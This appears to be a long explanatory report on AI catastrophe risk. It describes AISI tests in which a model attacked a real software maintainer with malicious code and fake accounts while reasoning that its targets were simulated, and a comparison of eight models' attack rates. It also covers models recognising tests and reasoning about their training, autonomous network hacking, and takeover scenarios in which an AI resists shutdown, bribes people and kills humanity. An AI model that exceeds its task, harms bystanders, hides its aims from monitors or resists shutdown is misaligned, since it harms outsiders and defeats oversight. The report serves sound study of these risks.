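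The worst of these was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code and that AISI found no resulting harm. AISI also said that the test conditions didn't reflect how customers use Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation.

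During the attack, Mythos 5 stated that its targets were simulated characters. AISI wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary the model was working from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet's responses so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was acceptable.

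After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. An honest mistake doesn't explain these attacks well, because the model could draw the right conclusion. The drop from every run to 3 of 25 suggests that a direct instruction influenced its behaviour much more than evidence of harm did.

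Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern motivated reasoning. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. This matters for oversight because many monitoring systems read a model's written reasoning. In one of Anthropic's incidents, its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the reasoning made it look legitimate.

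To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, the team also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and tested eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the runs where it did not try, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
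| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mostly because it expected to fail, so its 0% rate is weak evidence of what it would do with more skill. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with capability, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model stated that the responses from its tools were fabricated, which they were. It may have attacked because nothing seemed real. Järviniemi and colleagues point out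 that the attacks still broke its instructions.

### Persistence or hostility

Few investigators of these incidents think the models meant harm. Järviniemi and colleagues believe that a tendency to complete its task probably drove Mythos 5, though they lacked the information about its training to settle the matter. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its own operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

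Ordinary users report similar problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. The largest category, at 43.4%, is overeagerness. About 79% of the complaints describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% describe severe harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and a language model sorted them, so they are better evidence of the kinds of problems people have than of how often those problems occur.

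The agents in these cases were probably being persistent rather than malicious, but the argument for existential risk doesn't require malice. Carlsmith's argument depends on a system gaining power and keeping it, whereas an agent that breaks rules to finish an assignment has no obvious reason to continue once the assignment is done. That could change if companies give agents open-ended assignments, such as running a business or a research programme for years.

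### Better behaviour or better test-taking

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations, either because training improved them or because they became better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

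Both could be partly true. Gray Swan's results help a little because they come from ordinary office and programming tasks, but a model might recognise those as tests too. A score on one kind of misbehaviour is also a poor guide to another. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of AISI's.

### Models that reason about their own training

A system that hid its aims until release would first have to understand that it was in training. Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, reported evidence of such understanding in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026). The Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that its actions during training would affect how later versions behaved. It appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Apollo warns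 that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them.

OpenAI has described something similar in one of its experimental models. By the end of a training stage meant to improve its abilities, the model sometimes produced such elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards that researchers couldn't tell whether it thought it was in training. It could also correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewarded obeying dangerous instructions.

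This supports the precondition for deception, but not the claim that any model has a secret long-term aim. Models learn from text that includes many discussions of how AI training works, and could repeat such reasoning without having a stable goal. Apollo draws this distinction in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on its earlier work with OpenAI. The speaker says that scheming in the worrying sense requires coherent goals that a model pursues across situations, and that current models "don't really do this". Apollo therefore tested for isolated covert actions instead.

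### What the systems are able to do

A badly aligned system is dangerous only if it is capable, and AISI's tests show how quickly AI systems are getting better at hacking. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in.

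AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in during every run they completed, with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12, with its last run stopped by an unrelated technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

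Thesis9 also lists the reasons for caution: AISI had switched the models' safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security evaluator Irregular, reports that the model succeeded in all of Irregular's tasks on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not defeat fully hardened targets, and it scored 52% on tasks that involved avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This lack of progress is somewhat reassuring, because avoiding detection matters a great deal in a conflict with people who are trying to shut a system down.

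OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general aim. Before releasing Astra, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model met this standard. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below Critical.

Hacking is only one of the abilities in the first premise, but it is important because a system that can break into networks may be able to obtain money, computing power or copies of itself. However, breaking into an undefended network is much easier than defeating a government that knows it is under attack.

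### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

The International AI Safety Report is the closest the field has to an official scientific consensus. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 independent experts contributed to the 2026 edition, published in February. They judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous abilities might go unnoticed before release.

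The Hugging Face breach, the Mythos 5 attack and the Zero Energy result all came after that assessment. The experts' description of what AI systems lacked is now out of date on autonomous work and hacking. Their conclusion about loss of control may still be right, because people could still stop and correct the systems involved in these incidents, though they didn't always notice in time to do so. Anthropic found one of its four incidents, from January 2026, at least six months after it happened.

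### Inferring from today's systems to stronger ones

Incidents like these can refute general claims that something won't happen. It is no longer plausible that AI agents stay within their instructions unless told to misbehave, or that they recognise harm and therefore avoid it. Mythos 5 recognised the harm when AISI asked about it and attacked anyway.

Estimating how a much more capable system would behave is far harder, because the trends conflict. Greater skill removes the practical obstacles that now keep some models from misbehaving, but better training may remove the inclination to misbehave. The falling rates of misbehaviour in Anthropic's newer models are consistent with training having that effect. Nobody knows which trend will prove stronger. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises in which models are told to attack systems, and a model that goes too far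 in those might still behave well in other work, such as accounting.

Tests of behaviour also become less informative as models improve. If a model attacks a bystander, that is evidence of a problem even if the model thought the bystander was simulated, and AISI advises other testers to treat it that way. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is much weaker evidence. For now, a model's written reasoning helps researchers interpret such results, but they can't be sure that it reflects what produced the behaviour.

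The last steps of the argument, in which a system defeats human resistance and people can't recover, remain untested, because no safe experiment could test them.

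## The catastrophes they consider plausible

Researchers write scenarios when experiments are impossible. A scenario traces one route from today's world to a catastrophe, which gives critics specific claims to dispute. It is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because each added detail makes that exact route less likely. Several routes that share few assumptions are more worrying than one vivid story, because preventing one leaves the others possible.

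Most of the people who wrote the best-known AI catastrophe scenarios work at universities or small research groups, and their scenarios often portray AI companies unfavorably. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, nevertheless calls AI-driven extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

### Who intends the harm

Andrew Critch, who studies AI at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, classify scenarios of "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They sort the scenarios by who intends the killing: a state, another institution, a few individuals, an AI system, or no one.

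These five categories cover every case, because the killing is either intended or not, and anyone who intends it belongs to one of the four kinds of killer. Their completeness doesn't show how likely any category is. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the earliest one on the list. Critch and Tsimerman borrow a rule from murder law and count an omnicide as intentional if someone means to kill some people and ends up killing nearly everyone. They offer one story for each category, as a possibility to avoid.

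In the unintentional story, robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all work, and become the world's main producers and customers. Farmland becomes worth more for solar panels than for growing food. Food runs short, and pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up. Humans have too few votes and too little money to change anything, and most of them starve.

In the story about states, countries automate their industries, trade less, and so have less to lose from war. They give drone fleets fixed rules about when to strike back. One violation triggers a response that crosses another threshold for retaliation, and the exchange grows into a world war that the machines continue while the people they defend die out.

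In the story about institutions, governments go to war with robotics companies that can mine, build and fight without outside help. One company attacks a foreign country without permission, its own government uses force against the company, and similar conflicts break out elsewhere. Another company, fearing defeat, releases a pathogen and tries to bargain using its private vaccine, but fails.

The people in the fourth story want humanity dead, for reasons ranging from revenge for past atrocities to a wish to end suffering. They rehearse their plan with their AI systems in simulated worlds until they have removed its flaws.

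In the last story, a social media company's AI system realises that people might switch it off. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a more capable system. The two systems seize the internet and win a war with the help of humans who side with them. The systems keep the survivors content until they have built an economy that needs no people, then use the living world, including humans, as fuel and building material.

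That ending shows why catastrophes can be hard to sort by intention. The systems were trying to get materials and the deaths were a side effect, so the killing might equally count as unintentional. Intention is easier to judge in humans, and it matters a great deal for policy there, because a government can deter a state or arrest an individual, but neither method works when a catastrophe results from millions of ordinary business decisions.

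The taxonomy is also limited to killing. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through falling birth rates, and they have no category for a permanent dictatorship or for humanity surviving without power.

### Takeover by misaligned AI

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known takeover scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are a few months behind.

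"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its models to automate programming and then AI research itself. China steals its best model, which narrows the American lead. As the models improve, people understand less of what is happening inside them, and the models develop long-term goals that nobody intended. They begin to align their successors to themselves instead of to humans. Researchers then catch the leading model lying about work that might have exposed its aims, and the news leaks. The evidence is frightening but inconclusive, and OpenBrain and defence officials must decide whether to go back to a weaker model.

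In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, called "race", the developers press on with their AI model. It does well on tests, so the government deploys it across the armed forces and in policymaking. The model uses the competition with China to argue for still wider use. It directs a rapid build-up of robots and, once there are enough of them, releases a bioweapon that kills everyone.

The year in the title is an uncertain estimate. The team chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year for AI to match humans generally, but their median estimates were later. They also thought progress during that year could be about five times faster or slower than in the story.

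Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, puts the chance that such AI kills everyone at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) asks which abilities a system would need to do it, without relying on a particular scenario. *Media Monitor* (2026) lists the four he names. The system would need to hack, so that it could take over computers and move between them. It would need to persuade people to act for it and to conceal its thoughts from them. Its agents would also need to plan and coordinate. Irving thinks all four abilities are very close to what AI companies deliberately train their models to do.

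The tests and incidents of 2026 showed coordination between agents and hacking. The evidence for persuasion is weaker, since Claude Mythos 5's fake accounts failed to persuade the maintainer. Concealment is the hardest to assess, because a model that was good at it would leave little evidence.

Irving's list contains no physical skills. A system without robots would have to persuade or pay people to do its physical work, and if it killed everyone it would lose the workers who keep power stations and chip factories running. In *AI 2027* and Critch and Tsimerman's last story, the AI avoids this problem by waiting until machines can maintain themselves. This dependence on people makes sudden extinction in the next year or two harder to believe. It also suggests that an economy able to run without human labour would be a warning sign, and one that would be hard to hide. It is much less reassuring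 about disempowerment, because a system could take control while it still depended on human workers.

Other warnings may already have come. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) point out that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, about two months before they attacked other companies. The public learned only in August how serious the episode had been. *AI 2027* anticipates this kind of delay, and its team expects the gap between the AI that companies have and the AI the public knows about to widen once AI does the research.

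If that is right, rules that apply only when a company releases a model would come too late. In the race ending, the critical decisions concern a model that OpenBrain is using internally. Regulators would need to inspect such models during development and have the power to stop work even when the evidence of danger falls short of proof.

### Deliberate use for mass killing

An AI doesn't have to be misaligned to be misused. A system that faithfully did whatever its user wanted would help a user who wanted to commit mass murder, so progress on alignment helps against misuse only if developers also teach models to refuse some requests and users can't get around the refusals.

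In one scenario, someone wants to kill on an enormous scale but lacks the expertise. An AI system supplies it, either because its safeguards fail or because the attacker has a copy without them. The attacker then obtains the necessary materials and equipment, and public defences fail to contain the result. Biological weapons cause the most concern because a disease can spread far beyond where it is released. *AI 2027* includes a model that could give terrorists substantial help. Its developer assures the government that the model will refuse to help them, but has no way to check that the training worked.

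AI might increase the number of people who could attempt a biological attack. A government with biological weapons usually fears retaliation against its cities, but a handful of fanatics may not, and such groups have been limited mainly by their own incompetence.

I can easily believe this scenario would cause a catastrophe, but I doubt it would cause extinction. Expert advice doesn't give anyone practical skill or materials, and the defenders would have AI too. The plot could fail at many points, and everything would have to work the first time. Critch and Tsimerman get around this by having the plotters rehearse in a simulation, but the simulation would have to accurately model both the technology and how a whole society would react.

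A risk of a million deaths is reason enough to act, so lawmakers don't have to settle whether an attack could kill everyone. The relevant rules would require developers to test models for dangerous knowledge, maintain working safeguards, and protect models from theft. They would also limit publishing the most dangerous models for anyone to download. Controls on laboratories and materials also help because they work whichever AI system an attacker used. Thwarted plots and blocked requests would give some warning, but a competent group with its own copy of a model might attack without any.

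### War and accidents driven by competition

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, a world war that nobody wants starts much like an industrial accident, although every individual strike is deliberate. Leaders tighten their drones' rules during negotiations to look tough, and later can't loosen them without looking weak. By the time the fighting starts, governments have let machines decide when to use force, opposing fleets' rules trigger each other faster than people can intervene, and switching the drones off has become politically damaging.

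*AI 2027* describes a different route to war. If superintelligence would give the leading country a decisive military advantage, its rivals can make a deal, accept what the scenario calls "effective surrender", or fight before the leader gains that advantage. War could start this way even if no AI malfunctioned and no country was close to superintelligence, because a government that wrongly believed its rival was close would have the same reason to attack.

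Beliefs of this kind are central to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) by Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. He compares them to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail, and argues that the expectation of superintelligence could disrupt society before the technology arrives. Existential-risk researchers therefore have a reason to be careful with their own language, since a public that constantly hears about a decisive race may demand that its government win it.

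However, governments have kept nuclear weapons under human command for decades, through several crises. No leader benefits from letting a machine start a war. Countries do face pressure to automate when an attack might arrive within seconds, but they can automate their defences without automating the decision to escalate. A world war might also leave enough survivors to rebuild.

The warning signs are relatively public, since journalists and diplomats already watch arms purchases, military doctrine, falling trade and broken-off talks. National AI law can do little here, because a country that restrained only itself might feel more exposed. The remedy has to be an agreement between rivals, for example to keep humans in charge of the use of force, with enough inspection that neither side has to guess how close the other is. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the *AI 2027* team now favours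 a similar agreement on AI development, in which all the major powers would avoid a race to superintelligence, beginning with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. It requires neither a malicious actor nor a sudden leap in technology. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mainly because institutions can't function without people. This dependence has always existed, so it is easy to overlook how much it protects us.

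In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People earn money by being useful, and businesses produce what they spend it on. If AI does the work more cheaply, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and what they want has less influence on what the economy produces.

The state would change in a similar way. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes can neglect their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded by AI profits. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. Machines that did their jobs would remove that check. Culture has had a comparable check, since ideas that ruined a community tended to die out with it. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas whatever happened to the humans.

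At each step, someone has a good reason to continue. A company that insists on human review loses customers to a faster competitor, and a country that holds back falls behind its rivals. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers more dependent on AI. All this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, so solving the alignment problem for individual systems wouldn't prevent it.

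Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can then afford to live, but they rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but lose their say in how the world develops. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Only absolute disempowerment would kill people on a large scale, and it requires much stronger assumptions. As evidence that owning property isn't enough to keep control, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. This is a good example of relative disempowerment,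 but the aristocrats didn't starve, and most people today own far less than they did.

People might get no warning from ordinary statistics. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise as automation advances and then collapse before it is complete, so workers could be doing unusually well shortly before losing their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to track AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions it makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for humans to follow.

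Jedlička makes the best case against the scenario. He objects that in it, feedback only ever makes things worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Real people who lost their incomes and status would organise, vote, strike and perhaps riot, and such reactions have slowed or redirected many technological trends in the past. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that countries which held back would lose ground. This explains how resistance could fail, but not why there would be so little of it that the process looked gradual. Jedlička himself expects major social conflict, which isn't especially comforting either. His objection is also weaker if the change takes five years instead of fifty, because political movements need time to form.

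To counter this danger, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. Such rules would differ from safety tests for frontier models. They expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule makes companies give up, the more they gain by evading it. They also admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process altogether. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places much of the work after the technology is developed, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

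David Krueger (2026), who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and teaches at the University of Montreal, thinks humanity could go extinct quickly through a "rogue AI" or slowly by losing its influence. He wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems, which would address both dangers.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. Decisive risk is the risk that a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or unrecoverable decline. Accumulative risk is the risk that a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

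Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates the second with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake media have destroyed trust, surveillance has weakened democracies, and criminals use household devices to get into other systems. Society survives all this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer believe their governments or one another can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

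Critics who focus on present harms already study nearly every ingredient, and Kasirzadeh argues that treating social and existential risks as separate subjects leaves blind spots between them. The last step, from collapse to existential catastrophe, is the weak point, because past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But COVID-19 shows only that shocks spread fast. The world recovered from it, and she needs to explain why it wouldn't recover from something worse.

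The two categories need different institutions. Kasirzadeh compares the controls needed for decisive risk to nuclear non-proliferation, with central monitoring of advanced AI development and an emergency response. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

Gradual disempowerment fits neither definition. It isn't decisive, because it isn't abrupt. *Dimensional Characterization* treats it as accumulative, but it needs no triggering event and no collapse. Humans could lose their last chance to regain control during an economic boom, and nobody would know when it had happened.

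The race ending of *AI 2027* is hard to classify for the opposite reason. People willingly hand over power for months, and then a single attack wipes them out. Kasirzadeh's definitions don't separate how slowly the danger builds from whether it ends in a sudden break. For a regulator, the most important date is the last one on which people could still reverse course. Even in a scenario that ends suddenly, that date may come long before the end.

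### Seizure of power by a small group

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that a few people could use AI to seize a state. Plotters have always needed the cooperation of many others, from the soldiers who occupy buildings to the officials who keep the government running, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plot. AI systems that could do the same jobs and obeyed one leader would make that cooperation unnecessary.

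Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that openly serve a head of state or a company's chief executive, and about hidden loyalties that someone could build into a system before an army or a ministry adopts it. They also worry that a small group could keep the most capable models for itself. In the past, dictators have fallen when their supporters deserted them, but *AI 2027* suggests that rulers with loyal AI systems could stay in power without having to answer to the law, the public or even their former allies.

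As with misuse, alignment doesn't protect against a coup, because the coup succeeds only if the AI does as it is told. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* notes that if AI systems took over a country and handed the power straight back to the person who had asked for it, alignment would seem to be working. The commenter also argues that plotters would make an AI takeover more likely, because they would have to trust their systems to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems under control. An attempted human coup could therefore end in an AI takeover, which is another case that is hard to place in a taxonomy based on intentions.

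But the plan needs a large lead in AI. If several companies have models of similar strength, the plotters' opponents will have them too. A coup in one country also leaves the rest of the world free, so it would be an existential catastrophe only if that country could dominate all the others. People who expect a few months' head start to become overwhelming, as in *AI 2027*, have to take that possibility seriously, while those who expect steady AI progress can reasonably treat a coup as a threat to particular democracies.

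Secrecy would probably be the first warning, especially if a company or government used models far more capable than the public ones and restricted who could examine them. Another would be replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems controlled by a single office. Useful rules would require outside audits for hidden loyalties and keep enough humans in the security forces that they could still stop an illegal order by refusing it. The rules would also give courts, legislatures and opposition parties access to AI as capable as the executive's.

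### Rules that help in one scenario and harm in another

The "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* shows how a sensible response to misalignment can concentrate power. The American government merges the leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. They switch to models whose reasoning people can read, catch misalignment as it emerges, and build a superintelligence that obeys its instructions. Those instructions come from a committee of company leaders and government officials, who now have power over everyone else. Fortunately, they use it in ways that are mostly good for the world.

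The merger itself does not make that outcome likely. Closing rival projects reduces the pressure to cut corners, but it also removes the organisations best able to resist the committee if it behaved badly. The table gives my judgement of what would happen in each scenario if governments allowed only one or two closely supervised projects to build frontier AI.

| Scenario | Likely effect of concentrating frontier AI in a few hands |
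|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Helps, because there are fewer systems to inspect and less reason to hurry |
| Deliberate mass killing | Helps, because there are fewer copies to steal or abuse |
| War between states | Uncertain: a treaty is easier to check, but rivals may see a single national project as a weapons programme |
| Gradual disempowerment | Does little to slow automation, and puts more wealth in fewer hands |
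| Seizure of power | Harms, because plotters need fewer accomplices and face no equal opponent |

If companies instead published their most capable models for anyone to use, a would-be dictator would face well-equipped opponents, but terrorists would be well equipped too. Nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous, and more developers could make the mistake that leads to an AI takeover.

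Critch and Tsimerman decline to propose solutions because any means of preventing omnicide requires someone to have the power to prevent it, and the choice of who should hold that power is political. An international body strong enough to stop every dangerous project would itself be a target for people who want to control it.

Kokotajlo's team has since tried to resolve the dilemma. Rodriguez and Cox describe its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. People use the intervening years to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Several companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly, so no committee ends up in sole control. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that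 make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their work.

Openness conflicts with Christiano's call for companies to guard their research secrets. Outsiders can't check methods they aren't allowed to see, but publishing those methods would also help anyone who plans to break the deal.

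## How likely they think catastrophe is, and what the numbers mean

People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean their own estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. These estimates range from close to zero to close to 100%, mostly because people disagree about AI but partly because they count different events as doom.

### Individual estimates

The table lists some estimates that circulated in 2026. Scribner collected the figures for Hinton, Amodei, Yampolskiy and LeCun, and EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports Turner's.

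| Person | Figure | Event | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of AISI | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date for the deaths |
| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | 10–20% | "Doom", not defined further | None reported |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | A "catastrophic outcome" | None reported |
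| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | One in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years |
| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center founder | About 50% | AI takeover, which people might survive | Three years |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom", not defined further | None reported |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number, but "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", not defined further | None reported |

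Only Hubinger, Irving and Turner are clearly talking about everyone's death. Amodei's catastrophic outcome might be that or something milder. The time frames differ too. Irving thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but that is not a prediction of when anyone would die. Someone could consistently agree with both him and Hubinger by expecting a 50% chance of extinction eventually and a little over 10% by 2036.

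In September 2026 Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, without a deadline. In October he gave the same figure for AI killing humanity within ten years. The two probabilities would be equal only if nearly every takeover killed everyone within that decade. More likely, he uses "one in three" as a round figure for a range of bad outcomes. According to EconoTimes, he called it an intuitive judgement from his experience in AI safety. Irving doesn't claim precision either. His coin-flip estimate reflects several basic questions that the field hasn't settled, and he doesn't expect it to settle them before it is too late to change course.

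The estimates also rest on different assumptions about what people will do. Christiano's 50% assumes that development continues as fast as possible. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the current risk low, and that his figure concerns future AI without proper safeguards. Turner told his audience that the outcome "depends on what we do next". A low p(doom) is therefore a poor argument against regulation if the person who gave it assumed that governments would regulate.

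### Turning a ten-year figure into a yearly one

A yearly figure is easier to compare with other risks. Suppose that Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% over ten years and that the risk is the same every year. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving all ten years, so its chance of surviving any one of them is the tenth root of 0.9:

yearly risk = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

The annual risk is slightly above 1% because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before. The same calculation gives about 4% a year for Turner's estimate and about 21% a year for Christiano's, although Christiano was estimating the risk of a takeover.

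Small changes in wording can greatly change these figures. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030". A 10% risk over about four years works out to 2.6% a year, two and a half times the yearly risk implied by Hubinger's wording.

The assumption of constant risk is also unrealistic, since Hubinger thinks today's models pose little danger. If the risk were 0.1% a year for the first five years, it would have to be about 2% a year for the next five to reach the same total. On that view, most of the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet, and people still have some time to reduce it.

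### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Surveys can show whether a few outspoken people are typical of their field. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey to compare many AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own if they wish. Its three rounds were in September, October and November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026.

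The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems pursuing unintended goals. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

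The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks that the panel rated most severe overall.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
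| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to unsafe systems | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, it still gave every risk at least a 5% chance. The first three risks in the table stayed above 10%, as did environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The figure for misalignment fell by eight percentage points, to 9%.

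The confidence intervals overlap so much that the order of the top few means little. The intervals also cover only uncertainty about the panel's average, not the possibility that the whole panel is wrong.

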